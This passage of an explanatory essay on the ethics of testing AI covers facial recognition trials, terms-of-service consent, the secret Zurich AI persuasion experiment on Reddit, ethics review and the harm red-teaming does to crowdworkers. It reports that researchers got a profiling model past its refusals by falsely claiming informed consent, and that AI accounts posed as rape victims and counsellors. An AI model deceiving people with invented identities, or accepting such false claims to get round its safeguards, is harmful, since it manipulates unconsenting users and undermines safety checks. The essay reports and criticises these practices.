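People who are not in custody can also face consequences for refusing a test. Between 2016 and 2019, London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. During the trials, a match could lead officers to stop someone. In December 2018 the force announced that officers would not treat people as suspicious merely for declining to be scanned. The next month, in Romford, a man covered the lower part of his face as he passed the cameras. Officers stopped him, photographed him and, after an angry exchange, fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour.

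Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the trials and published an independent report in 2019. Of the 42 matches they could assess, officers confirmed only eight as correct. Fussey and Murray criticised the police for treating people who avoided the cameras as suspicious, because this made it hard to say that people who walked past had agreed to be scanned.

Although the police could answer that they fined the man for his behaviour, not for covering his face, the argument would not have happened if they had let him pass. If people have a right to decline a scan, stopping those who exercise it penalises them for refusing, and a passer-by who sees this has reason to keep his face uncovered.

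The force has used the technology in ordinary policing since 2020. Avoiding the cameras is not in itself an offence, and officers have no general power to make anyone walk past them. But section 60AA of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 lets officers order people to remove face coverings in an area where an officer of at least inspector rank has authorised it because of expected crime. Someone who sees the warning signs in time can usually take another street, if another street leads to their destination.

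### Consent through terms of service

Users of online platforms can usually leave, so the main problem with their consent is that they lack information. When researchers altered Facebook's News Feed, the Data Use Policy they later cited as consent did not list research among the company's internal uses of data. Facebook added "research" to the policy about four months later.

Even a clearer policy would have informed few users. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to sign up for a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. The terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% of participants missed this and other planted clauses.

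A study of real shoppers found even less reading than the experiment with students, who may be less careful because they have no money at stake. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 households' visits to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those looked at it too briefly to have read much.

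A court may enforce terms that nobody read, because a contract generally depends on whether a person had fair notice and showed agreement. Informed consent, however, requires people to understand what they are agreeing to. Accepting terms of service can therefore give a company some legal protection for an A/B test, or for Meta's tests on suspected bots, without making the users informed participants.

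A platform could do better by asking about experiments separately, in a sentence or two, and letting people who refuse keep the service. That would help much less in a prison. If Securus added a line about AI to its recording notice, prisoners would know more about what happens to their calls, but they would still need the phone.

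## Whether ethics boards catch harmful tests

People who cannot refuse a test, or do not know about it, depend on someone else to refuse for them. At universities, this is usually an ethics board. In April 2024, a board at the University of Zurich considered a plan to test AI chatbots on members of a Reddit forum. The board identified the main problems and advised the researchers to fix them, but they ran the experiment in secret anyway.

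### The experiment on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes the poster reconsider, the poster awards it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers ran AI accounts there to find out how persuasive language models are among people who don't know they are in a study. They have kept their names secret, and described their method in an anonymous extended abstract from 2025, *Can AI Change Your View?*

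Their software filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments, and the models writing the reply also received these guesses. In the community-aligned condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on comments that had earned deltas. The software generated 16 candidate replies to each post, and a judge model chose one in a knockout tournament. An AI account then posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes. The researchers say that one of them reviewed every comment for harmful content.

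404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the prompt for the profiling model as saying that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", so the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. None of the users had consented. The researchers most likely included this false claim because the model might otherwise have refused to profile strangers. If so, they bypassed the model's safeguard by lying about informed consent, which is itself a safeguard.

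The accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The abstract, which the researchers wrote before the experiment ended, has results for 478 posts. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and community-aligned replies 9%, compared with a human baseline of just under 3%. The personalised replies outperformed 99% of the individual users in the comparison.

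Profiling people was the most intrusive part of the design, and it made no clear difference. The 95% confidence intervals largely overlap, at 13% to 25% for personalised replies and 12% to 23% for generic ones.

The headline rates may also be too high. The researchers had commented on 1,061 posts by then, but they excluded more than half because the posts had since been deleted, and people who delete their posts may be harder to persuade. Counted against all 1,783 comments, the 137 deltas come to just under 8%, still well above the human baseline. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* also criticizes the researchers for having no controls for bots and trolls, so some of the deltas may have come from bots.

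### Invented identities

Many of the comments relied on made-up life stories. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the moderators' announcement to the forum, listed accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. The Decoder found another that argued against banning paid surrogacy and claimed to have been a surrogate mother.

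The moderators later released the comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them from 33 accounts. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label each comment and checked samples by hand. In 657 comments, or 43%, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession, an ethnic group or a past trauma. These claims were false, because no such person existed behind any of the accounts. If a researcher did read every comment before it was posted, the researchers must have thought the false identities acceptable.

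Jaidka and Ahmed also report that 46% of comments targeted the identity of the person they answered, but this is weaker evidence of manipulation. Their examples include mentions of "teenagers" and "American tourists", which may have nothing to do with the person reading. The comments' claims to authority are stronger evidence, since 65% appealed to personal experience and 75% to outside sources, while earlier studies found that most human comments on the forum made no such claims. The comparison is rough because the human comments came from other discussions. The analysis also can't show which tactics earned deltas, or whether the personalised accounts lied more than the others, because the released data do not include the condition behind each comment.

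### What the ethics committee was told

According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, a researcher then employed at the university submitted the plan to the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences as one of four studies, and it was the only one that used AI bots. The committee called the plan "exceptionally challenging". A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee advised justifying the approach better, informing participants as much as possible, and complying fully with the platform's rules.

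The experiment could not have taken place if the researchers had obeyed the forum's rules, which ban undisclosed AI comments. The moderators say they would have refused permission if anyone had asked. But the university says its committee's assessments are recommendations and not legally binding. The researchers wrote in their abstract that the committee had approved the study, and did not mention the committee's advice.

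The committee's rules of procedure are the University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020). The committee can give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with conditions, or a negative opinion. The rules include no procedure for checking whether researchers meet the conditions, and they don't give the committee the power to stop a study that has begun.

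They also allow group applications, which cover several related studies. Researchers only have to describe each study in as much detail as they have worked out when they apply. The moderators say the Zurich team cited this provision to them. They also say the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it again.

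Under the rules, researchers "should" submit an amendment if a change to their study means they can no longer give a clear "no" to a question they answered "no" on the faculty's ethics checklist. They judge this for themselves. The test also works poorly for studies that were worrying from the start, because a team that has already answered "yes" to a question about deception could make the deception much worse without changing its answer. But guessing people's ethnicity and politics from their old posts looks like a new problem, so the Zurich team probably should have submitted an amendment.

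### The warning, the legal threat and the decision not to publish

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it was over. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The committee replied that it had investigated carefully and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The committee had no legal authority to block publication, and the university thought that suppressing the study would be disproportionate because the project "yields important insights" and its risks were minimal. The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April, after the committee had replied.

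Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company had banned the accounts and was preparing formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, and apologised. The university says they made the decision on their own, but they made it after a legal threat and a public outcry, and no reviewer had required it.

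The university also said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards, and that it was therefore not responsible for the project. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she did not know whether to investigate the university or the individuals. Yet the researchers, who were not under the university's supervision, had given the moderators the approval number from its committee and named the committee in their abstract.

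The committee promised stricter review and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. The University of Zurich's advice to applicants from that September, *Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik Antrags* (2025), recommends naming the committee on consent forms as a contact for complaints. This is sensible, but people in a secret experiment never see a consent form. The university's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026) says the person responsible for a study should fill in the checklist before collecting data and then decide whether to apply for review. A researcher who sees nothing wrong with a study may therefore never submit it.

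### Whether the experiment was defensible

The researchers gave the moderators a version of the safety argument, saying that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They also pointed out that people come to r/changemyview to hear arguments against their own views. heise's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* reports that they wanted conditions as realistic as possible and thought the likely benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

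This argument has some merit. Most earlier studies of AI persuasion used paid participants who knew that researchers were watching them, and a propagandist would not ask for consent. The researchers say that in four months no forum user raised a concern that AI had written the study's comments, which is useful to anyone who runs a forum. But Reddit removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms, and Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the company has since improved its tools for detecting such activity.

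The people who posted on the forum had asked for arguments from other people, and its rules gave them reason to expect that. The comments were also checked less carefully than the researchers implied. A magazine report in the AI Incident Database quotes them as saying that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions", but The Decoder describes one account that argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

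The experiment also probably did not have to be secret. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. That method can't show whether the original poster would have changed their mind, but it deceives nobody. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four later experiments in which all participants gave informed consent. They knew they were in a study, which the Zurich team wanted to avoid, but the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI, which would have spoiled the comparison. An Oxford ethics committee and a review board at the UK AI Security Institute approved that work.

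Some critics worried more about the forum than about its individual members. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asks whether people will still trust that they are not talking to bots, and whether the community can serve its purpose if they don't. One of the moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first, but would not accept manipulation of members.

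In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says that if she had reviewed the plan, she would have checked that the risk was low, that no other method could answer the question and that the knowledge was worth having. These checks resemble the usual criteria for waiving consent. She would also have required the researchers to tell participants afterwards and let them withdraw their data, and to get the moderators' permission first, as researchers do with a school's administration.

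Hurst thinks that posing as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, since people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. But she admits she might not have predicted it. A reviewer who sees only a plan cannot know what a language model will write. The committee would have had to ask for sample comments, or look at the study again after the first week, to catch the false therapist.

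### How boards handle AI research

The Ada Lovelace Institute found that ethics boards usually review a project only once, before it starts, although many of the harms of AI research become visible later. Members are often unpaid volunteers who lack the time or training to assess AI, and researchers tend to see the boards as compliance checks. The boards' principles come from medicine, where a doctor knows the patient, and are harder to apply when a researcher has only a username or a row of data.

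One paper's examples of work that passed institutional review include image-recognition programs that supposedly identify gay people or criminals from their appearance. A board that asked only whether the people in the photographs had consented could miss the danger to everyone else.

The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends reviewing high-risk projects at several stages, such as when researchers collect data and before they publish. It also wants boards to include the perspectives of people the research will affect. The Zurich committee's rules require at least seven members with expertise in different fields, most of them professors in the faculty, and at least one from another faculty or institution. Other university groups also have representatives, but the people under study do not. A forum moderator on the committee could have said at the first meeting that the experiment broke the forum's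 rules.

None of this evidence shows how often boards fail. The Ada Lovelace Institute's findings come from existing literature, workshops and eight interviews, which are good evidence of what reviewers find difficult but not of how many harmful studies they approve. Boards' successes are also hard to count, because when a board persuades a researcher to drop a secret experiment, there is no scandal and usually no paper.

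Many studies may not go to a board. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 analysis of studies that used Reddit data, only 13.9% of which mentioned an ethics board or a similar term. Some of the others may have had approval without mentioning it. Reading public posts is also much less intrusive than arguing with the people who wrote them.

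### Review inside companies

Some companies have their own ethics committees, structured like university boards. Employees read a proposal before the work begins and can ask for changes. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that committees at AI companies are often better funded than university boards, and that some have tried to consider a technology's wider effects on society, which university boards rarely do.

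Many corporate ethics boards keep their procedures and decisions secret to protect the company's intellectual property, and make outside experts sign strict non-disclosure agreements. The public therefore cannot tell whether or how often they refuse projects. The Ada Lovelace Institute mentions two controversial projects that corporate laboratories approved: a Microsoft chatbot capable of spreading disinformation and a Google paper that contributed to the surveillance of China's Uighurs.

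Company review also varies in what it covers. Facebook's News Feed experiment did not go through university review. Meta's later experiments on suspected bots did go through review, but the reviewers relied partly on the terms of service. A company committee also has a stronger conflict of interest than a university board, because professors who review a colleague's study may want to be kind, but their salaries do not depend on the result.

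### The NeurIPS checklist

Conferences can ask about ethics review even when no board has seen the research, because company researchers want to publish too. NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, requires authors to include a completed checklist at the end of their paper. In question 15, they must state whether the paper describes the risks to study participants, whether the researchers disclosed those risks to the participants, and whether an ethics board or equivalent approved the work. They answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and give a short justification.

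Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Shield*, answered "not applicable". They had built software that looks for dangerous content in the reasoning that some AI models write out before they answer. To test it, three AI safety researchers each read 2,200 samples of this reasoning and labelled them as safe, potentially harmful or harmful. The topics included violence, sex and child abuse. Li and colleagues said that the researchers "only annotated" text from AI systems or existing test sets, and that the paper therefore involved no research on human subjects.

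This is a reasonable reading of the question, since the experts were judging the software and nobody was studying them. They were also experienced researchers in the field and probably knew what they would be reading. But a company that paid strangers by the task to read the same material could give the same answer for the same reason. Reviewers would then learn nothing from the checklist about how the reading affected those workers, whose legal status the next section discusses.

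The NeurIPS guidelines for question 14, on crowdsourcing, repeat a rule from the conference's code of ethics that people who do data collection or other labour should earn at least the minimum wage in the data collector's country. However, these two questions set no standard for how much disturbing material annotators may read.

Question 15 doesn't require researchers to seek approval either. According to its guidelines, approval may be required depending on the country, and authors who obtained it should say so. Researchers in a country with weak rules can therefore satisfy the checklist by following those rules. The Zurich team would have had to admit that it had not disclosed the risks to participants, but when asked about approval, it could have repeated the sentence from its abstract.

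### Reach, power and judgement

The Zurich committee gave good advice in 2024. It identified both the lack of information for participants and the breach of the forum's rules, so poor judgement does not explain why the experiment went ahead. The committee had no power to enforce its advice and no routine for finding out what the researchers did next.

A binding refusal from the ethics board might not have stopped the study, because the lead researcher had left the university and anyone can open a Reddit account. It would still have made the project less attractive, since many journals and conferences do not accept research that has failed ethics review. It would also have stopped the researchers from telling the moderators that the study had been approved.

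The committee's judgement looks worse in hindsight. The university called the risks minimal and gave trauma as its example, which is a harm to individuals. It seems to have given little weight to the harm Gilbert describes, where members who were never in the experiment start to doubt that the person confiding in them is real. Jaidka and Ahmed suspect that research ethics generally overlooks such harms because it concentrates on individual consent. They suggest future guidelines may need to require consultation with communities and disclosure of AI authorship, and to forbid impersonation in forums for debate. The size of the harm is uncertain. The moderators and many members were plainly angry, but that does not show how many people left the forum or came to trust it less.

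The limited reach of ethics boards is probably the biggest problem for AI testing as a whole, and extending it would take new law. A stricter committee in Zurich would not affect a company that runs the same experiment on its own platform, or a prison department that classifies its test as management.

The failures in Zurich would be easier to fix. A university could make its approval lapse when the responsible researcher leaves or the design changes, and require a new application. Journals and conferences could ask for the board's letter instead of relying on the researchers' statement that the board had approved the work. An editor who read the Zurich committee's opinion would have learned that it considered the study exceptionally challenging and wanted the participants informed.

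## What exposure to harmful content does to crowdworkers

Ethics boards protect the people a study is about. Researchers often regard the crowdworkers who read or provoke harmful output as hired help, so a board may never ask what the work does to them. But these workers are more directly exposed than anyone else to the harm researchers are testing for, and many can't easily refuse the work because they need the pay.

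A safety labeller reads text or looks at images and marks what breaks the rules. Developers use the labels to build filters or to train a model to avoid such material. A red-teamer usually plays a user with bad intentions, records what the model produced and how serious it was, then starts again. The same person may do both jobs. *AI Taskers and Trainers*, a page by Clarkson Law Firm, which represents such workers, lists flagging content and testing for harmful responses among a data annotator's usual tasks.

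### Reading harmful text and writing it

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that writing harmful prompts can hurt people in ways that reading harmful text does not. Someone who reads a racist post can dismiss it as a stranger's opinion, but a red-teamer trying to get a racist answer has to imagine what a racist would ask, and the answer is a reply to their own words. Red-teamers who do this well may feel it proves they have a nasty imagination.

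They connect this with moral injury, the guilt or shame people can feel after doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. Because witnessing counts, reading harmful content can cause moral injury too, but a person who took part has more reason to feel guilty.

Most of the evidence cited for harm to red-teamers comes from other activities. American veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), even after researchers accounted for how much violence they had seen. Killing a person is so unlike typing a prompt that this proves little about red-teaming. A closer comparison is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. They knew the learner wasn't real but still showed signs of stress, though less when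 the learner communicated only by text. Knowing that a chatbot isn't a person may therefore not fully protect someone who acts out something cruel with it, but stress during an experiment is very different from lasting illness.

Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* that research on red-teamers is scarce. Pendse and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which red-teamers reported guilt, poor sleep and constant watchfulness, and felt worse about themselves the better they were at the job. But when the AI company Anthropic measured its red-teamers' wellbeing, they felt positive about their tasks. Anthropic had consulted content-safety specialists about protecting its crowdworkers, which may have helped. People who hate such work may also quit before anyone surveys them.

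Researchers could test whether writing prompts is worse than reading outputs by showing two groups the same outputs and having only one group write the prompts. None of this evidence comes from such a comparison.

### The KAIST study

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) at KAIST, a South Korean university, measured how red-teamers felt before and after a session. They recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many South Koreans assume to be less able. Each volunteer spent 45 minutes trying to make a commercial chatbot, usually ChatGPT, express that prejudice, and rated how harmful its answers were. The volunteers made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

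The researchers took more care than most employers probably would. Their advertisement warned of offensive content, and they explained the risks again aloud before each session. They screened applicants for symptoms of trauma and turned away seven. Sessions lasted two to two and a half hours, including surveys and an interview, and paid $38. Anyone could stop at any time and keep the full fee. Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress. Afterwards they offered a guided meditation, talked the experience through with each volunteer and gave out contact details for free counselling.

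Distress still rose sharply (Cohen's *d* = 1.08), as did negative emotions (*d* = 1.00). Here *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes, so it doesn't measure how severe the distress became. If those changes roughly followed a bell curve, about 17 of the 20 volunteers finished more distressed than they started.

The volunteers also became more conscious of the stigma attached to their group (*d* = 0.71), and their esteem for the group fell (*d* = 0.47). The fall in group esteem is less certain, because it only just reached statistical significance and was one of ten comparisons. The volunteers' individual self-esteem did not change significantly.

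Five volunteers reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend further support. One described a pounding heart and found herself accepting the chatbot's insults instead of contesting them. Others felt ashamed, drained or afraid for their future. No volunteer reported sustained distress, but the free counselling was available for only a week and the researchers did no long-term follow-up.

Some of the interviews support the idea that writing is a burden in itself. One volunteer felt ashamed of having to present himself as inferior to draw out an insult, although all his attempts failed, according to Kim and colleagues. The source of the insults also mattered. Another volunteer said of a chatbot's answers that "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me", because chatbots learn from so much human writing. Such an answer is harder to dismiss than one stranger's opinion.

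Most volunteers were still glad to have taken part and willing to do it again. Fourteen wanted more than 45 minutes. In interviews they said they were proud of exposing the prejudice, had become more critical of AI and felt they were protecting people like themselves. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a greater sense of agency, which is plausible, but they did not measure agency on a scale before and after. Volunteers may also have described the experience kindly because they had just spent two hours with friendly researchers. Feeling positive about the work did not prevent distress either. One volunteer said she was proud of getting the answers but that they had hurt and saddened her.

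The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the distress came from the insults. Volunteers found the task hard, rating their effort at 8.4 out of 10 on average, and those who felt more frustrated by it also had larger rises in negative emotion. A comparison group looking for harmless faults, or for prejudice against somebody else, would have helped separate these causes.

It is hard to say whether paid workers would fare better or worse than the volunteers. The volunteers faced insults about themselves, which most red-teamers don't face all day, and the researchers had chosen people whom the stereotype had upset before. But the volunteers did the task only once, for less than an hour, and the researchers had turned away the applicants who seemed most at risk.

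### Evidence from paid work

Public concern about safety labelling dates largely from January 2023, when *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, to label descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and self-harm. OpenAI used the labels to build a tool for keeping such content out of ChatGPT. The workers took home less than $2 an hour, and all four whom *Time* interviewed described the work as mentally scarring. Their accounts showed that reading text alone could disturb people badly, though four interviews are too few to establish how common the harm was.

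The clinical evidence is mostly about social media moderators. In December 2024 the *Guardian* reported that a psychiatrist had diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 former Facebook moderators in Kenya. These were medical assessments, which carry more weight than a questionnaire. But the moderators had lost their jobs and were suing Meta and its contractor, and there was no comparison group. They had also watched videos of real violence, so the rate among people who label chatbot text may be much lower. In a survey of 188 moderators, cited by Pendse and colleagues, those who saw distressing content more often had more lasting distress.

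Workers in the United States have taken such complaints to court. On 17 January 2025, contract workers sued Scale AI, which supplies labelled data to AI developers, and two related firms in a federal court in California. According to Morgante (2025), in *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit*, they alleged that the companies had not accurately disclosed how disturbing the work was, had ignored requests for support and had retaliated against people who complained. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, which advises employers, some workers described hours-long conversations in which an AI system kept asking follow-up questions about disturbing scenarios. They said the work had given them PTSD, depression and anxiety.

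Scale disputed the claims. According to All Global News' *Scale AI Faces Third Worker Lawsuit in a Month*, the company said it warned workers about sensitive content, let them withdraw from tasks at any time and gave them access to wellness resources. It also said it took on no projects involving child sexual abuse material. That may not contradict the workers, who complained of having to deal with child sexual assault as a topic.

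Scale later agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle a different case, McKinney v. Scale AI, while denying liability. According to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a state court has preliminarily approved the settlement, which covers people who worked for Scale in California between December 2020 and February 2026. McKinney was about wages and employment status, so the settlement is not evidence of whether the content harmed anyone.

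A similar case against TikTok shows why courts may seldom settle that question. Reece Young and Ashley Velez moderated TikTok videos for outside firms, and sued TikTok itself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion to Dismiss* (2023) treats TikTok's control as the primary question, ahead of what the videos had done to them. Velez had signed an arbitration agreement with her employer, Telus, and Courthouse News reports that the judge held her to it even though she was suing only TikTok. Young settled in August 2025 on undisclosed terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Settles Mental Harm Lawsuit From Content Moderator* (2025). Private arbitration and confidential settlements may compensate a worker, but the public learns little from them about how dangerous the work is.

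### Workers or research subjects

People who want to protect crowdworkers disagree about whether to rely on research ethics or labour law. Under the Common Rule, a human subject is a living person "about whom" a researcher obtains information. In *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022) argue that the word "about" decides most cases. If researchers give two groups of crowdworkers different instructions and compare their performance, the data are about the workers, so the workers are human subjects. If researchers pay people to label text and train a model on the labels, the data come from the workers but are about the text, so the workers are not human subjects.

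Their main argument is that researchers often label data themselves, and nobody thinks they are then experimenting on themselves. A task should have the same status whoever does it. If supplying information for a study were enough to make someone a subject, every member of a research team would be one.

Kaushik and colleagues also discuss a project similar to red-teaming, in which researchers paid crowdworkers to get unsafe replies from a chatbot in order to train safer chatbots. The workers may not have been human subjects, because the study was about the chatbot. But the researchers also classified the offensive language people had used, and someone could later use such data to study which workers tended to write what.

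This creates a loophole. One team can collect the data without review because it analyses only the chatbot, and another can study the workers without review because it never interacts with them and doesn't have their names. If a single team did both, it would need a board's approval or an official exemption. Kaushik and colleagues propose extending the rule to researchers who release such data, and having boards review related studies together.

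The KAIST volunteers were clearly research subjects, because the researchers measured their distress. If the university had instead hired them for the same 45 minutes and recorded only the chatbot's responses, they would probably have counted as staff, although the work would have upset them just as much. The distinction makes sense as a definition of research, but it means that an ethics board has the least reason to get involved when nobody is checking how the workers feel.

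Some institutions avoid this result by treating all crowdworkers in machine learning as human subjects, which a paper by Shmueli and colleagues also suggests. Few researchers seem to do this. Of 703 crowdsourcing papers at three leading language-technology conferences from 2015 to 2020, only 14 mentioned an ethics board's approval or exemption.

Being a research subject would give a worker an independent review of the task before it starts, an explanation of the risks and the right to leave without penalty. It would not guarantee a decent wage, and it would not help most people who work for private companies, which the Common Rule usually doesn't cover.

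Kaushik and colleagues would rely on employment and workplace-safety law to protect crowdworkers who are not research subjects. Pendse and colleagues also see red-teamers' mental health as a workplace-safety issue, and compare psychological support to a firefighter's protective clothing. Clarkson Law Firm notes that employees in California are entitled to the minimum wage, overtime, breaks and repayment of their expenses. But unlike research subjects, who must be free to stop, employees may lose their jobs if they refuse an assigned task.

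Many crowdworkers get neither kind of protection because companies classify them as independent contractors. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business doing that kind of work. King & Siegel think a company like Scale would struggle to pass this test, since labelling data is its business. Enforcement is less certain, and Gazetteer SF reports that the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale.

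Labour law seems a better basis than research ethics for protecting people who do this work for a living, because it covers pay and can deal with harm that builds up over months, while an ethics board usually reviews a project once. But the two most useful protections in the KAIST study came from research ethics. The volunteers knew what they would face, and they could stop without losing money. An employer could offer both protections without classifying workers as research subjects.

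### Whether the remedies work

Warnings let people avoid work that they know would hurt them, but they don't make the work harmless. The KAIST volunteers had clear warnings, and a quarter of them still reacted badly. Warnings also do little for someone who can't afford to refuse the work. Screening has a similar problem in paid work. A volunteer whom researchers turn away loses $38, but a worker who admits to nightmares may lose their income, and so has a reason to hide them.

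The right to skip a task does little for workers who lose money by skipping. An employer who pays by the task could offer other work at the same rate, or pay by the hour. Bonuses can also undermine the right. In one experiment on reading comprehension, Kaushik and colleagues paid crowdworkers 15 cents for each question they wrote and another 15 cents if it fooled a model. A red-teaming company that copied this scheme would pay workers twice as much for prompts that drew harmful answers. Kim and colleagues suggest also counting a chatbot's safe answers as achievements, which would weaken that incentive.

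Even with full pay, people may not stop when they should. Only one KAIST volunteer ended the task early, by ten minutes, so at least four of the five who reacted badly finished it. Their sense of mission may have kept them going. A fixed time limit would protect such people better than a right to stop that they don't use, and someone other than the worker should also be able to end the task.

Rotation means moving people between disturbing and ordinary work. The survey linking more frequent exposure to more distress gives it some support, and researchers recommend varied caseloads to protect social workers from exhaustion, but neither source tested rotation among red-teamers. Rotation also exposes more people. If a project involves 400 hours of graphic material, splitting it among 40 workers instead of ten cuts each person's exposure from 40 hours to ten. That is an improvement if harm grows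 quickly with long exposure, but if even a short session hurts some people, rotation may increase the number who get hurt.

Employers can also make the material less intense. Moderators told researchers that turning off the sound and shrinking the picture helped. Kim and colleagues cite research in which showing people images in greyscale reduced the burden without impairing their judgement, while heavy blurring made risks harder to assess. These methods are cheap and have better evidence behind them than most, but they don't help someone who has to write a cruel message and read the reply.

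The evidence for counselling is mixed. In a study of moderators that Pendse and colleagues cite, distress was lower among those who had mental health services available and those who talked to colleagues, but it did not differ significantly between those who used the services and those who didn't. Counselling may still help, because the most distressed people may be the most likely to seek it. Some moderators avoided counsellors because they feared that their employer would learn what they said, or that their descriptions would traumatise the counsellor. Independent counsellors who know the work might avoid both problems.

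Colleagues can support each other, but crowdworkers often work alone at home, and confidentiality agreements can make them afraid to talk. Pendse and colleagues suggest paying experienced red-teamers to support others, and allowing people at different companies to discuss how the work affects them without revealing technical secrets. They also suggest routines like those actors use to separate themselves from a character after a performance. For example, a red-teamer might keep a separate computer profile for the work. These ideas are sensible and cost little, but nobody should treat them as a substitute for reducing exposure until someone has tested them on red-teamers.

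Automated red-teaming, in which one AI system writes prompts to test another, could spare workers most of the prompt writing. If posing as a malicious user is the worst part of the job, this would be a large improvement. Someone would still have to check samples of the results, but that is closer to ordinary labelling. Pendse and colleagues warn that people might be left with whatever the automated tools handle badly, which could be stranger and more disturbing than what they see now. A company could then report a 90% cut in total hours of human exposure even though the few remaining workers saw more disturbing material.

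Kim and colleagues also think that people who have experienced a prejudice notice forms of it that outsiders and automated tools miss. Their volunteers drew on real slights from relatives, employers and parents looking for a tutor. Better models may learn to imitate such scenes, and a later section covers what simulated users can replace. When developers still need people with that experience, the KAIST results support short sessions, pay that doesn't depend on finishing and follow-up that lasts longer than a week.

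## Whether the same facts can be learned from people who agree

Whether a test without consent is ever necessary depends on what testers could learn in other ways. They can use old records, shadow tests, volunteers or simulated people, but each method reveals only some of the facts.

Suppose a jail wants to know whether AI software can detect planned crimes in prisoners' phone calls, as Securus's models are meant to do. The software scans 10,000 calls, of which 10 concern a planned crime. It flags 8 of those 10 and wrongly flags about 200 of the others, or 2%.

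| | Planned crime | No planned crime | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 200 | 208 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,790 | 9,792 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

As with iBorderCtrl's lie detector, most flags are wrong because the innocent far outnumber the guilty. Only one flag in 26 is correct. A live test would also show this, but by then staff might have searched or punished some of the 200 innocent callers.

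### Past records and shadow tests

The jail could start by running the software on last year's recordings and comparing its flags with the crimes on record. This is quick and cheap, but the records list only the crimes that officials discovered. If officers mostly listened to one gang, most of the known plots will be that gang's, and software that simply flags its members will look accurate. If the software catches a plot that officers missed, it will look like a false alarm. The jail also can't learn from old calls how prisoners will talk once they know about the software.

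In a shadow test on current calls, staff never see the flags. Independent listeners work out which calls concerned a crime. If each call lasts 15 minutes, they need 52 hours to check the 208 flagged calls, only 8 of which were flagged correctly.

The jail can measure the software's false alarms with little listening, but finding the two plots it missed is much harder. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged calls would have about a one-in-five chance of including at least one of them, and listening to all 10,000 calls would take 2,500 hours.

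Listening is also an intrusion, since the prisoners have not agreed to let a researcher hear them talk to their children. But a shadow test does far less harm than a live test, and it may make the live test unnecessary. If the jail can't spare officers to check 26 calls for every real plot, the shadow results are reason enough to drop the software.

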